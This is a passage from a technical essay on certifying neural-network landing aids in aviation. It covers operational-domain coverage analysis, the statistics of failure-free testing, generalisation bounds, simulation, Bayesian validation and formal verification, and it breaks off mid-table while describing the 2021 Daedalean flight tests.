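Since nobody can fill billions of cells with flights, developers look for cells they can leave out. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, describe a method for doing this, developed at DLR. It has five steps:

1. **Grouping.** Developers merge parameters that describe similar conditions, such as the type and intensity of precipitation. They check that this does not hide a difference that matters for safety.
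2. **Dependencies.** They identify how the remaining parameters depend on one another, and separate relationships that follow from physics from those they can only estimate from data.
3. **Constraints.** They turn these relationships into rules that remove cells which are unreachable or have no bearing on safety.
4. **Binning.** They divide the remaining space into bins, ideally with finer ones where a parameter has more influence on safety.
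5. **Coverage test.** They count the occupied cells, list the empty ones, and run new scenarios until coverage reaches 100%.

The demand for 100% coverage is stricter than DM-08, which does not set a level, and stricter than the "all pairs" wording for performance in LM-16. Stefani and colleagues read the guidance as requiring proof that the domain has no gaps.

They tried the method on VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system that tells a pilot to climb, descend or hold when another aircraft comes close. Five variables define its domain:

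| Variable | Range | Bins at first | Bins after the first cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude of the other aircraft | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advice given | 9 values | 9 | 1 |

The full product of the bins has 55,296,000 cells. Collapsing the other aircraft's vertical speed and the previous advice to one bin each reduced this by a factor of 288, to 192,000.

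Stefani and colleagues then applied two physical constraints. The other aircraft is too far above or below to be a threat if the gap cannot close in the time left. With a vertical speed of at most 3,200 ft/min, or 53.3 ft/s, and a near-collision threshold of 100 ft, the largest relative altitude that still matters is

$$h_{\max}(\tau) = \min\left(1500,\; 100 + 53.3\,\tau\right)$$

in feet, with τ the time to closest approach in seconds. At 10 seconds the limit is about 630 ft, and beyond about 26 seconds the whole altitude range remains relevant. The other constraint removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically. Together the two left 76,416 cells, 60% fewer than before.

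The 1.97 million existing simulation records occupied 6,455 of the 192,000 cells and 2,001 of the 76,416 (2.62%). They averaged about 300 per occupied cell and left almost 97% of the 192,000 cells empty, whereas an even spread would have put about ten in each. Stefani and colleagues had expected low coverage because nobody had designed the earlier scenarios to fill the domain. For them, the useful result is the list of empty cells, which they can convert into new simulations.

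The first cut, which collapsed variables, removed far more cells than the physical constraints did, although the paper's reported reduction of about 60% covers only the constraints. The researchers could collapse the other aircraft's vertical speed because it flew level in every scenario they considered. Full coverage of the 76,416 cells would therefore provide no evidence about encounters with a climbing or descending aircraft, which the original domain included. Restoring that variable alone would raise the count before constraints from 192,000 to more than 6 million. It would also weaken the altitude constraint, because two aircraft can close a gap twice as fast as one. The researchers collapsed the previous advice because it serves to keep successive instructions consistent and does not describe where the aircraft are. But reversing advice at the wrong moment is also a failure, and this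 coverage test could not show whether anyone had tested for it.

The constraint that excludes diverging aircraft is also less safe than it looks. Suppose the aircraft is 200 ft below the other one and descending slowly, with half a minute to go. The encounter is harmless if the descent continues, but a wrong instruction to climb could create a conflict. A test should check whether the network gives that instruction, so I would keep those cells in.

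### Applying the method to a runway camera

Physical constraints would also reduce the number of cells for the runway camera. The revised landing cone from Bougacha and colleagues, for example, rules out steep banks close to the runway. Even if constraints removed 60% of the broad domain's cells, as they did in the collision-avoidance case, 2.4 billion would remain. To match the 288-fold reduction, developers would have to collapse whole parameters, but the obvious candidates all change the image. Roll tilts the runway, and weather changes its contrast.

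Some dependencies in the broad domain are statistical. For example, snow on a desert runway is rare but possible. Stefani and colleagues would let developers leave out combinations of conditions with negligible probability if the certification authority agrees. For severe failures, that probability has to be very small. If a combination occurs on one approach in 100,000 and always makes the detector fail, the resulting failure rate is 100 times the illustrative limit for a hazardous failure. Many rarer combinations can together produce the same rate.

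The method also applies only to parameters with a meaningful order. Developers can convert times of day into levels of illumination, for example, but a concrete runway in the desert and an asphalt one on the coast have no natural order. Stefani and colleagues say that such categories need separate treatment. Developers can easily count them with one bin per category, but deciding how fine to make the categories is harder, since "a runway on a coast" covers many different scenes.

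Most importantly, the collision-avoidance network takes as input the same numbers that define the cells, so a cell specifies that input to within one bin width, except for the collapsed variables. For a network that takes camera images, a cell specifies only the flight conditions, and countless different images can match them. DLR calls its study a proof of concept and leaves larger domains to future work.

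### Alternatives to counting every cell

Covering the pairs in LM-16 would take far fewer images than covering every cell. The broad domain has eleven parameters, which form 55 pairs. With ten bins for each geometric parameter, these pairs have 3,649 combinations of values, compared with 6 billion cells. Each image covers 55 combinations, so a few hundred well-chosen images could cover them all. Measuring performance at this level is also feasible. If 200,000 images were spread evenly over the 30 combinations of light and weather, each combination would have more than 6,000 images.

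A test set that covers every pair of conditions can still miss failures that need three conditions together. A low sun ahead, standing water and a short distance can together put a bright reflection across the threshold. A test set can include every pair of these without including all three, for instance if the sun and the water appear together only in images from 5 km away. Covering all triples of values would take 87,920 combinations, which is still manageable, but nobody knows beforehand how many conditions a neural network's failure depends on.

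Other measures don't use bins. One is the volume of the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the data. Stefani and colleagues point out that it ignores how densely the data fill the interior. In the narrow domain, 64 images at the extreme corners of the six parameter ranges would produce a hull that covers the whole domain. Yet those images would occupy only 64 of a million cells, and none would show a normal approach. Developers can instead draw a sphere around each data point and measure the volume that the spheres fill. The result depends heavily on the chosen radius and can exceed 100% of the domain's volume.

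Kernel density estimation replaces each data point x_i with a smooth bump K_h of width h and averages the bumps:

$$\hat{f}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K_h(x - x_i)$$

Low values of the estimate show where data are thin. The estimate scales better than a hull and, unlike a count of occupied cells, distinguishes one stray image from a thousand. But the developer still has to choose the width of the bumps and the density that counts as sufficient. With wide bumps, a gap between two clusters of images disappears from the estimate.

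EASA mentions principal component analysis as a quick visual check. It projects the data onto the two or three directions in which they vary most, and empty areas in the plot may indicate missing data. The plot doesn't show gaps along other directions, so it may miss gaps in small details such as glare on a runway corner, which account for little of the variation between images.

A check closer to counting cells comes from *ForMuLA*, a 2023 project in which EASA and the aerospace company Collins studied formal methods (mathematical techniques for proving properties of a system). According to Stefani and colleagues, the check divides the domain into subspaces and requires a sufficient number of examples in each, whereas the DLR method requires only one. The project generates samples with techniques such as Latin hypercube sampling, which cuts each parameter's range into as many slices as there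 are samples and uses each slice once. This spreads the samples evenly over each parameter individually. But 1,000 such samples put 100 in each of the ten bins of every geometric parameter and still reach at most 0.1% of the million cells. The project demonstrated the check on two categorical parameters, the pattern of missions and the operating environment, and judged the result by looking at the distribution. It did not specify how fine the subspaces should be.

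*Machine Learning Application Approval* (MLEAP Consortium, 2024) describes the broadest trial of such tools. It is the final report of a two-year project for EASA by Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the company Numalis. The consortium identified more than fifteen factors that influence whether data are complete and representative, from how developers specify the domain to other aspects of data quality. It then tried academic methods and commercial tools on small, well-understood data sets, on larger ones, and finally on data from aviation tasks, including collision avoidance for drones, which uses a few numerical inputs, and detecting damage in photographs of aircraft.

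None of the tools isolated even a subset of the factors. According to the MLEAP Consortium, all the methods still give "fuzzy" results that need rigorous analysis by experts, and none is sufficient by itself. Numerical representations of air traffic control speech gave no helpful results. The consortium nevertheless called its findings encouraging and dismissed few of the methods. It recommends using the ODD to specify the data beforehand, then using the trained model's behaviour to find where the data need improvement.

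EASA drew on the project's early results and accepts that completeness must be assessed case by case, using several methods and usually extensive expert judgement. This is realistic, but it makes the outcome hard to predict. Two competent teams could examine the same runway images and disagree on whether they are complete, and the guidance gives no numerical threshold for resolving the disagreement.

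### What an occupied cell shows

An occupied cell shows only that the data include that condition. The coverage ratio does not depend on whether the model was right, so a cell in which the detector missed the runway counts as much as one in which it succeeded. Stefani and colleagues describe coverage as necessary but not sufficient for safety and compare it with tests of ordinary software. A test exposes a programming error only if it runs the faulty code, that code corrupts the program's state, and the corruption reaches an output. Placing a data point in a cell corresponds only to the first of these steps.

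A correct answer on one image in a cell is only weak evidence that the model is reliable throughout that cell. If a detector fails on 10% of the images that belong to the cell, a single test image will pass nine times out of ten. The failing images may also share a feature that the cell's definition leaves out, such as glare or fresh paint on the runway threshold. Estimating reliability within a cell takes many independent images, and coverage alone does not determine how many.

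It is easy to overestimate how independent validation images are of the training data. Balduzzi and colleagues randomly set aside some real images for validation, but expected the network to score about as well on these as on its training data, because they might be very similar to training images taken a fraction of a second earlier or later. They therefore also held back whole approaches in one set and all the approaches to certain runways in another. A cell count treats all of these images the same, although an image from an unfamiliar runway is much better evidence of how the network will generalise.

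Some researchers instead measure coverage using the model's internal representations. A network's intermediate layers turn each image into a list of numbers that represents the features the network uses. Developers can record these lists for the training and test images and check whether the test set covers the same regions of the feature space as the training set. This might reveal factors that nobody listed in the ODD. For example, if glare changes the numbers, images with glare will form a separate group even if their listed parameters match those of other images.

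Stefani and colleagues explain that covering the listed conditions does not guarantee coverage of the network's internal states, because similar inputs can end up far apart inside the network and different ones close together. They regard the two kinds of coverage as complementary. Internal coverage also has weaknesses. The landing cone has definite limits, but nobody has a list of the internal states that the domain can produce, so the ratio has no reliable denominator. The numbers also change whenever developers retrain the network. And if the network confuses a highway with a runway, it may represent both in nearly the same way internally, so that images of one seem to cover the other.

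### Filling cells with synthetic images

Synthetic images can fill cells that flights cannot reach. A thousand computers, each rendering ten images a second, could produce one image for every cell of the broad domain in about a week. EASA accepts synthetic data to make up for incomplete or unrepresentative collections, but says test data should ideally be real, with synthetic data added where appropriate, for example at or beyond the limits of the flight envelope.

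It already allows one exception, for surrogate networks, which imitate an existing high-fidelity model. Developers may take all the test data for a surrogate from that model. Some collision-avoidance networks have to reproduce a table of correct answers, so the table can supply a reference for any cell. A runway camera has no such reference because it has to work in the real world, not in a simulator's version of it.

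Balduzzi and colleagues define synthesised data to include both rendered images and real images that have gone through any processing step the operational system lacks. Transforming real images this way is called augmentation, and they used it to expand their training data to about 100 million examples.

Augmentation works well for some parameters. Turning a camera on the spot shifts and distorts the picture in a way that depends only on the camera and the rotation, because no object moves in front of another. Software can therefore use one image with a wide enough view to compute what the camera would have seen at a different roll, pitch or yaw. These three of the six geometric parameters, with ten bins each, account for a factor of 1,000, so real images would need to fill 6 million cells of the broad domain instead of 6 billion. At 30 images a second, again assuming no repeats, that would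 take 56 hours of footage.

Moving the camera is harder because nearby trees and buildings shift against the background, so the software needs their distances. Changing the sun's position also means changing every shadow and reflection. A thousand rotated copies of one image fill a thousand cells, but they amount to one observation in most other respects because they share the same runway, weather and any dirt on the lens.

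Before rendered images count as test evidence, the applicant has to show that they contain the condition specified for the cell, as the aircraft's camera would record it. Rendered fog that looks convincing to a person may have the wrong contrast at the distance of the threshold. The camera in the FAA project had a fixed aperture and an exposure limit of 5 milliseconds, so in difficult light its pictures came out darker than the scene looked to the human eye. A renderer tuned to look natural would not have reproduced this darkening.

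The detector's errors on rendered images also have to predict its errors on real ones. Developers can test this in cells that have both by rendering the same runway from the same position in the same conditions and comparing the predicted corners. Comparing average errors is not enough, because a renderer can reproduce typical performance and still omit the rare reflection that makes the detector fail. The comparison also needs images from a different source than the training data. If one simulator supplies both, the detector may have learned its textures, and the test will not reveal this. EASA lists reliance on a single source among the causes of errors and bias in data.

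It is difficult to extend results from cells with both real and synthetic images to cells with only synthetic ones. A developer can test this by predicting the detector's errors in some unflown conditions and then flying them, which works for desert runways or a low winter sun. It does not work when the aircraft is close to the runway but pointing far away from it, which the Daedalean crews avoided because it was dangerous. Synthetic images are most useful for those cells, where developers are least likely to be able to confirm them with a real flight.

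The coverage analysis by Balduzzi and colleagues does not address the effects of augmentation and simulation, or how to control the differences between synthetic and real images. Applicants who include synthetic images should at least report coverage with and without them, and list the cells that contain no real images.

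## Estimating a failure rate from test data

An occupied cell shows that a test reached a condition, but a requirement such as 10⁻⁵ per flight hour sets a maximum failure rate. The best possible test result is a long run of approaches without a failure. If the approaches are independent and resemble those in service, the number of approaches determines how low a failure rate the result supports.

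Suppose each approach fails with the same probability p. All n approaches then succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the true rate were above 3/n, the test would have shown at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Assuming one approach per flight hour, the run has to be this long:

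| Required rate per flight hour | Approaches without failure | Time at 400 approaches a week |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 14 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 1,400 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 144,000 years |

The last column uses the traffic of a small cargo airline. Xwing ran one with 35 light aircraft and just over 400 flights a week. Two of the three co-authors on the certification study by Durand and colleagues worked at Xwing.

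These figures are minimums because they assume no failures. A single failure raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so showing a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ would then take about 470,000 approaches instead of 300,000. A function that only just meets the requirement has a 5% chance of completing the shorter test without a failure. For a 90% chance, a function's failure rate must be about 28 times lower than required.

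A failure-free run is also evidence only about the version of the model that was tested. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that only another long period without failure restores confidence. Retraining a network changes most of its weights, so the count of failure-free approaches should start again. Choosing among models causes a related problem. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) warns that evaluating several models on one test set can invalidate the guarantees drawn from that set unless developers control the process carefully. If 20 candidates each fail on average once in 100,000 approaches, and their failures are unrelated, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them completes 300,000 approaches without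 a failure.

### Frames and approaches

At 30 images a second, a 90-second approach yields 2,700 frames. About 111 approaches therefore yield 300,000 frames, but these can't substitute for 300,000 approaches.

One reason is that a failure rate per frame is much lower than the corresponding rate per approach. Testing 300,000 frames without a failure limits the rate to 10⁻⁵ per frame. If frames failed independently at that rate, 2.7% of approaches would contain a failure, because each approach has 2,700 frames. To keep the rate at 10⁻⁵ per approach, the rate per frame has to be 2,700 times lower. Showing that takes 810 million frames without a failure, which is 300,000 approaches. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, make the same conversion for a system that reads ten inputs a second, where a limit of 10⁻⁹ for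 a ten-hour mission becomes 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input.

The other reason is that frames from one approach share the runway, the light, the weather and any dirt on the lens. If fresh paint makes the network mislocate the runway threshold, it will probably do so in hundreds of consecutive frames. The correlation ρ measures this dependence. It is 0 if frames fail independently and 1 if all the frames of an approach fail or succeed together. m frames are worth about m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones for estimating an average failure rate. With ρ = 0.1, the 2,700 frames of one approach are worth about ten independent frames, and with ρ = 0.5 they are worth about two.

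Correlated errors also matter most to the aircraft, because software that tracks the runway from frame to frame can smooth out one bad frame but will pass on an error that persists. It therefore makes sense to treat a whole approach as one trial, and to define a failure as an error that lasts long enough to mislead whatever uses the output.

The three Daedalean flights in Florida produced some 20,000 images from about 40 approaches. If a detector made no mistakes on them, counting images would suggest an upper limit of 0.015% on the failure rate, while counting approaches would suggest about 7%. Even 7% may be too low, because approaches flown on one afternoon to a few runways share many of the conditions that could make a network fail.

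### An average or a limit for each condition

The 3/n bound holds for narrow and broad domains alike, as long as the test approaches are a random sample of the approaches in service. In either case, an applicant needs 300,000 approaches without a failure to show an average failure rate of 10⁻⁵.

That sample is hard to get in a broad domain. Suppose a low sun over a wet runway occurs on 0.1% of approaches and makes the function fail 1% of the time. This condition alone adds 10⁻⁵ to the average failure rate, which is the whole allowance. A random sample of 300,000 approaches would include the condition about 300 times, and the chance of seeing no failure among them is 5%, which matches the rule. But if crews avoid the condition and meet it only 30 times, the chance of seeing no failure rises to 74%, so the function would probably pass this part of the test.

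Weighting the results by frequency corrects for this, but any error in the frequencies carries over to the estimated failure rate. If the condition is ten times as common as assumed, its contribution is ten times as large. At an airport where one approach in ten meets the low sun and wet runway, the failure rate from that cause is 10⁻³, while the fleet average may stay close to 10⁻⁵. The fleet average would then understate the risk to passengers flying to that airport.

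A stricter rule would require a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ in each condition separately. The broad domain has 6,000 combinations of light, weather, surface, terrain and camera state, so testing each with 300,000 failure-free approaches would take 1.8 billion approaches. That total allows a 5% risk of error for each combination. Being 95% confident about all 6,000 at once would take about 1.17 million failure-free approaches per combination, or 7 billion in total.

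Allowing rarer conditions to fail more often does not reduce the total of 1.8 billion if the applicant has to prove the failure rate for each combination separately. Suppose each combination receives an equal share of the overall 10⁻⁵, so that one met on few approaches can have a high failure rate of its own. The rare combinations then need less test data, but the common ones need more by the same amount. Only pooling the results into one average reduces the total, and the result then depends again on how often each combination occurs.

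Grouping conditions coarsely requires much less testing. Establishing a separate limit of 10⁻⁵ for each of the 30 combinations of light and weather would take 9 million approaches. However, the result for each group is still an average over runway surfaces, terrain, camera states and any unlisted conditions.

### Generalisation bounds

Learning theory offers another way to predict performance on unseen data. It starts with the error measured during development and adds a margin for how much worse the model might do in service. EASA calls the difference between development error and in-service error the generalisation gap. In Objective LM-04 of its 2024 concept paper, it asks applicants to "provide quantifiable generalisation bounds", meaning upper limits on that gap.

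If a model is fixed in advance, its average error on a random set of images will be close to its true average, and the likely difference shrinks as the set grows. A training procedure, however, picks a model from a huge family of possible models because it does well on the training images, and part of that success may be luck. The more models there are to choose from, the lower the error that luck alone can produce. A bound based on training data therefore has to hold for every model in the family at once.

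A network's adjustable numbers allow a practically endless number of models, so counting them is no use. Theorists instead measure how many different behaviours the family can produce. For a model that answers yes or no, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d is the largest number of images to which the family can give every possible pattern of answers. A family that can fit any pattern on a million images can fit a million random labels perfectly, and its success on those images would then prove nothing. With n training examples, the bound that EASA quotes is

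$$G < \sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(2n/d) + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

where G is the gap and δ the accepted risk that the bound is wrong. More data tighten it, and a more flexible family loosens it.

The formula assumes that training and in-service images are independent draws from the same distribution. If the training images come from clear days, the bound applies only to clear days. Cima and colleagues call checking that inputs fit the development distribution "an essential prerequisite" for any guarantee on unseen data. In the formula, n is the number of independent examples, so counting consecutive frames separately inflates it, just as it inflates the length of a test run.

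Even when these assumptions hold, the result for a large network is rarely useful. Suppose d is one million, a plausible value for a network with millions of adjustable numbers, and n is 100 million independent images. The bound on the gap is then 0.23, so a detector that made no mistakes in training could still fail on 23% of new images without violating the bound. Reducing the bound to 10⁻⁵ would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ images. The bound is this loose because it covers the worst model in the family on the worst possible distribution of images, including networks that merely memorise their examples. Training usually produces a far better model than this worst case, but the formula does not account for that.

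EASA accepts that the bounds for large models are "often too large without an unreasonable amount of training data". It allows that sharper bounds may become available, and meanwhile points to bounds computed on separate test data. These don't depend on the size of the network, because the test images weren't used to choose the network, but they require a large test set. The simplest such bound, Hoeffding's inequality, needs about 15 billion independent trials to limit the gap to 10⁻⁵ with 95% confidence. The 3/n rule needs 300,000 for the same level because it uses the fact that no failure occurred. For rare failures, then, counting failure-free trials satisfies LM-04 with the fewest trials. Under Objective LM-14, applicants should verify their bounds on the test data, but neither objective specifies how small a bound has to be.

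The MLEAP Consortium tried several bounds on small models and then on aviation tasks. For moderately sized networks, the bounds gave precise limits on the generalisation gap, which the consortium takes as reason to be confident that performance on the test data will persist. For deep networks, the kind used on images, the bounds were inconclusive. How each bound behaved also depended on the network's structure, and some measures based on the size of a network's weights predicted good generalisation where it was poor. The consortium recommends supplementing the bounds with statistical tests, simulated scenarios and error analysis.

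The project set a target of 95% accuracy for its detector of damage on aircraft surfaces, and the consortium asks what such a figure means and how the remaining 5% of errors are distributed. Even if a tight bound on the gap confirmed the 95%, a 5% error rate would be too high for a runway detector that steers an aircraft.

### Testing for very rare failures

In 1993 two pairs of researchers studied the same problem in conventional software. Butler and Finelli, at NASA, considered a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over ten hours. Its mean time to failure is 10¹⁰ hours, so testing one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel would reduce this to 114 years.

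Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, for an observer with no prior opinion about the software, the probability of it running for a further time t without failure after a failure-free period t₀ is t₀/(t₀ + t). A thousand hours without failure therefore give an even chance of another thousand. This observer would have to see 10⁹ failure-free hours before the median time to the first failure was another 10⁹ hours.

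Both papers then discuss ways to avoid the long test. One way is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli did this with published data on a program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% as testers removed its first faults. On the fitted trend, the program would reach the target after 23 corrections, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years of running time.

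Another approach is to run several independently written programs and let them vote. If three versions each fail with probability 10⁻⁶ on an input and do so independently, two will fail together with a probability of only about 3 × 10⁻¹². But independence is hard to show. If each version fails 10⁻⁵ times an hour but joint failures occur 10⁻⁷ times an hour, a 100-year test will most likely contain no joint failure, and the versions will look independent. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson that Butler and Finelli cite, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini's explanation, which applies well to images, is that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, the next is more likely to fail too.

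A good record with earlier products is not enough evidence either. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next product still has a one in twelve chance of missing its target.

Neither paper argues that the targets are unreasonable. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour means about a 10% chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems. Their conclusion is about what anyone can demonstrate before service. Their later paper, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), found the basic message still valid but rejected the fixed limits of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ that others had attributed to them. How much a developer can show depends on the system and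 the available evidence.

Aviation accepts conventional software without a measured failure rate, and Littlewood and Strigini's 2011 article suggests why a neural network should still need one. Careful specification, review and proof are evidence that a program may have no faults at all, which is different from evidence that it fails at a particular low rate. A small program whose every line traces to a requirement could conceivably have no faults. But a runway detector that misplaces corners on some of its test images is known to have faults, so a measured rate is needed to establish how often they matter.

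### Simulation and targeted sampling

Butler and Finelli note an exception to their argument for systems that rarely receive an input and that testers can run much faster than real time. A feasible test of such a system may establish a very low failure rate. A landing function fits this description fairly well because it works for only 90 seconds in each flight hour. A thousand computers, each rendering and processing ten images a second, would complete 300,000 simulated approaches in about 23 hours, 30 million in 94 days, and three billion in 26 years. More computers would shorten these times.

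Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that cheap computing had made very extensive simulated testing feasible, and that the remaining doubt was about the test equipment and the method of judging whether each answer is right. For a camera, that equipment includes the simulator. A test without failures therefore bounds the function's failure rate only on rendered approaches. If the renderer leaves out a reflection that causes one failure in a million real landings, no number of rendered landings will reveal it. Showing that failures from all such omissions together occur at a rate below 10⁻⁷ per approach takes 30 million real approaches.

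Importance sampling reduces the number of trials further by testing mostly where failures are likely and correcting for this afterwards. The low sun over a wet runway is again an example, with its frequency of 0.1% and failure rate of 1%. With random sampling, a tester would need about 10 million approaches to see 100 failures in this condition. By simulating only this condition, the tester sees 100 failures in about 10,000 approaches, then multiplies the measured rate by 0.001 to get its contribution to the overall failure rate, 10⁻⁵, accurate to about 10%. The method takes the 0.001 as given and assumes that the tester has sampled every region where failures occur. An unsampled region contributes nothing to the estimate, and the calculated uncertainty may not reflect the omission.

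Adaptive stress testing is meant to find such regions. A learning algorithm controls the disturbances in a simulation and receives a reward for causing a failure through a likely sequence of events. It can find failures that engineers had not thought of, but only ones caused by the disturbances they let it vary. The method finds examples of failures but does not estimate their rate, and a search that finds none gives no upper limit on the failure probability. Durand and colleagues add that, as of 2023, the method worked for systems that make a series of decisions but had not been extended to models that process single images.

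### The Stanford and Xwing estimate

Durand and colleagues applied targeted sampling to a runway detector as part of a complete certification argument. They required a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁴ per approach, which would take 30,000 approaches without a failure to show by plain counting. They used Bayesian safety validation, an algorithm that Moss, the Stanford member of the team, had developed with others. It runs the detector on simulated images at a few points in the domain and fits a fast statistical model, the surrogate, that predicts success or failure everywhere else. The algorithm then uses the surrogate to choose the most informative next test, usually near the boundary between success and failure. After enough rounds, importance sampling over the surrogate gives an estimate of the overall failure probability.

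For the demonstration, the team reduced the domain to two parameters and assumed a distribution for each. The glide slope followed a bell curve centered on 3° with a standard deviation of 0.3°. The distance to the runway lay between 0 and 4 nautical miles, with short distances more likely. The team stopped after 33 rounds, with an estimated failure rate of 5.8 × 10⁻³, or 58 times the limit, to show what an applicant could do next. The options include improving the model or switching the detector on only within 2 nautical miles, where they say it would meet the requirement.

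Without the surrogate, even 33 successes, treated as random trials, would support an upper limit on the failure rate of only about 9%. Reaching 10⁻⁴ requires assuming that the detector behaves similarly at neighbouring points of the domain, so that a few successes are evidence for the whole area between them. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that validation cannot rely on such continuity in software, where failures come from particular combinations of events. For a camera, the assumption is also doubtful because factors left out of the domain's definition, such as glare, can make the detector succeed in one image and fail in another at the same point.

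The estimate also counts failures per image, while the requirement limits the share of approaches on which the function fails. An aircraft flies roughly one glide slope on each approach but passes through every distance, so drawing distances at random gives the share of images, weighted by distance, on which the detector fails. If most of these failures happen far from the runway, many approaches could contain some. Whether the function has failed on those approaches depends on what the tracking software tolerates.

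A certification team withholds the real test data from developers, and images from one landing never appear in both the training and the test set. This separation is stricter than usual, but the 3,488 test images came from only nine flights. If each flight counts as one trial, a perfect score would limit the failure rate only to 28%. The team also trained on all 65 airports that the airline served, so that the detector has seen every runway it will normally use. The team calls this healthy overfitting. It is a sensible way to make development resemble service, and it works by keeping the domain narrow. Durand and colleagues propose test flights at the points that the algorithm selects, to check both the simulator and the estimated boundary. These flights would test the surrogate where it is most likely to be wrong, though only along the parameters they chose.

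### Starting from prior confidence

A developer usually has some grounds for confidence before the final test, such as experience with earlier versions or a thorough review. Bayesian methods combine this prior belief with the test results. The usual objection is that nobody can justify a full prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only one belief, for instance that the failure rate is at most ε with probability θ, and the method uses the least favourable prior consistent with that belief.

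Suppose the requirement is a rate of at most b, with b larger than ε. In the least favourable case, all the belief in a good system sits exactly at ε and all the rest just above b, where a bad system is hardest to tell from a good one. After n clean approaches, the confidence that the requirement holds is at least

$$\frac{\theta\,(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta\,(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)\,(1-b)^n}$$

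With b = 10⁻⁷ and ε = 10⁻⁸, an assessor who starts with 90% confidence reaches 95% after 8.3 million clean approaches, instead of the 30 million the plain rule requires. One who starts at 50% needs 33 million, slightly more than the plain rule. A million clean approaches raise the first assessor's confidence only from 90% to 90.8%, so almost all of that confidence comes from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini reached the same result with a conventional prior. They found that to believe in a median time to failure of a million hours after a thousand hours of testing, an assessor essentially has to believe it beforehand.

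The 90% therefore needs its own justification. Their formula for track records would require a record of eight earlier products, all of which had achieved 10⁻⁸, and demonstrating that rate takes 300 million failure-free approaches per product. The products would also have to be similar, and Littlewood and Strigini note that no convincing measure of similarity between software products exists. A detector's good performance in clear daylight gives some reason to expect that it will work in rain, but hardly a value for θ. Like the 3/n rule, the method also assumes that the test approaches are a fair sample of those flown in service.

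### Proofs of local robustness

Formal verification aims to prove that a property holds for every image in a defined range, rather than testing a sample. The engineer picks an image and a range of allowed changes, for example up to two of 256 brightness levels at every pixel, and states a property, such as that no predicted corner moves by more than three pixels. One family of tools turns the network's arithmetic into constraints and searches for an image that violates the property. Another, abstract interpretation, calculates the network's outputs for the whole range of images at once, using shapes that are slightly too large but easy to calculate with. If the enlarged set of outputs satisfies the property, the proof is complete. If not, the result may not show whether the network violates the property or the approximation is too loose.

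A successful proof covers more images than any test could, but they are all close to the chosen image. When an aircraft 1 km away moves one metre sideways, the runway shifts by almost a pixel in a 1,024-pixel image with a 60° view. Pixels along the runway's edge change from grass to asphalt, and their brightness usually changes by far more than two levels, so the new image falls outside the proof. EASA says formal methods are promising for showing robustness but seem limited, for now, to such local evaluations. For some networks with few inputs, however, proofs can cover the whole domain, according to the MLEAP Consortium.

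The property is also weaker than correctness. A network can pass the proof while placing the runway threshold about 300 m too far along the runway, as long as its answer stays nearly the same for similar images. Also checking that the original answer was right fixes this for one image and its neighbours. To extend the claim to the whole domain, the engineer has to choose images at random, repeat the proof for each, and count how many pass. If 10,000 independent images all pass, the 95% upper limit on the share that would fail is 3 in 10,000.

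Durand and colleagues rejected formal verifiers for their detector because the tools were slow, handled only small networks of simple design, and mostly dealt with pixel noise. Better tools may handle larger networks. But covering a broad domain also requires the engineer to describe mathematically how each condition changes the image. Geometry describes the effect of a camera rotation almost exactly. For rain on the lens or standing water under a low sun, the proof would apply to the engineer's model of the rain or water, which someone would still have to compare with real images.

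## What evidence carries over from a narrow domain to a broad one

A failure rate measured on clear-daylight approaches holds only for approaches like those. An applicant who wants to add night, rain or more airports has to know how much of the existing evidence still applies. Experiments can help by changing only one condition and comparing the errors.

### New runways in the 2021 flight tests

One of the fullest public accounts of a learned landing system in flight describes a prototype that Daedalean and the FAA tested in Florida on 31 March 2021. The results are too old to measure current systems, but they are still useful because the crew flew the same system, on the same day, to runways that were in its networks' training data and to others that were not.

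In the system Balduzzi and colleagues describe, a camera under the right wing of a Cessna 182 took six 12-megapixel images a second. The system followed the usual three stages, with added software that tracked each detected runway from frame to frame. Its second network took a crop of 128 by 128 pixels and estimated six numbers that describe the runway's outline, including the angle between its sides and the vanishing point where they would meet. It estimated these instead of locating the four corners because trees or weather can hide the corners. The last stage also needed the runway's width, which came from a database, and a filter smoothed the resulting pose over time.

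The declared limits were daylight with the sun at least 5° above the horizon, visibility of at least 4 km, and a marked, hard-surfaced runway between 2 and 0.3 nautical miles away. The crew flew 18 approaches in two flights, besides the final landings at their base:

| Runway | Approaches in the training data | Test approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Sebastian 10 | 25 | 4 |
| Sebastian 23 | 2 | 7 |
| Vero Beach 12L | none | 4 |
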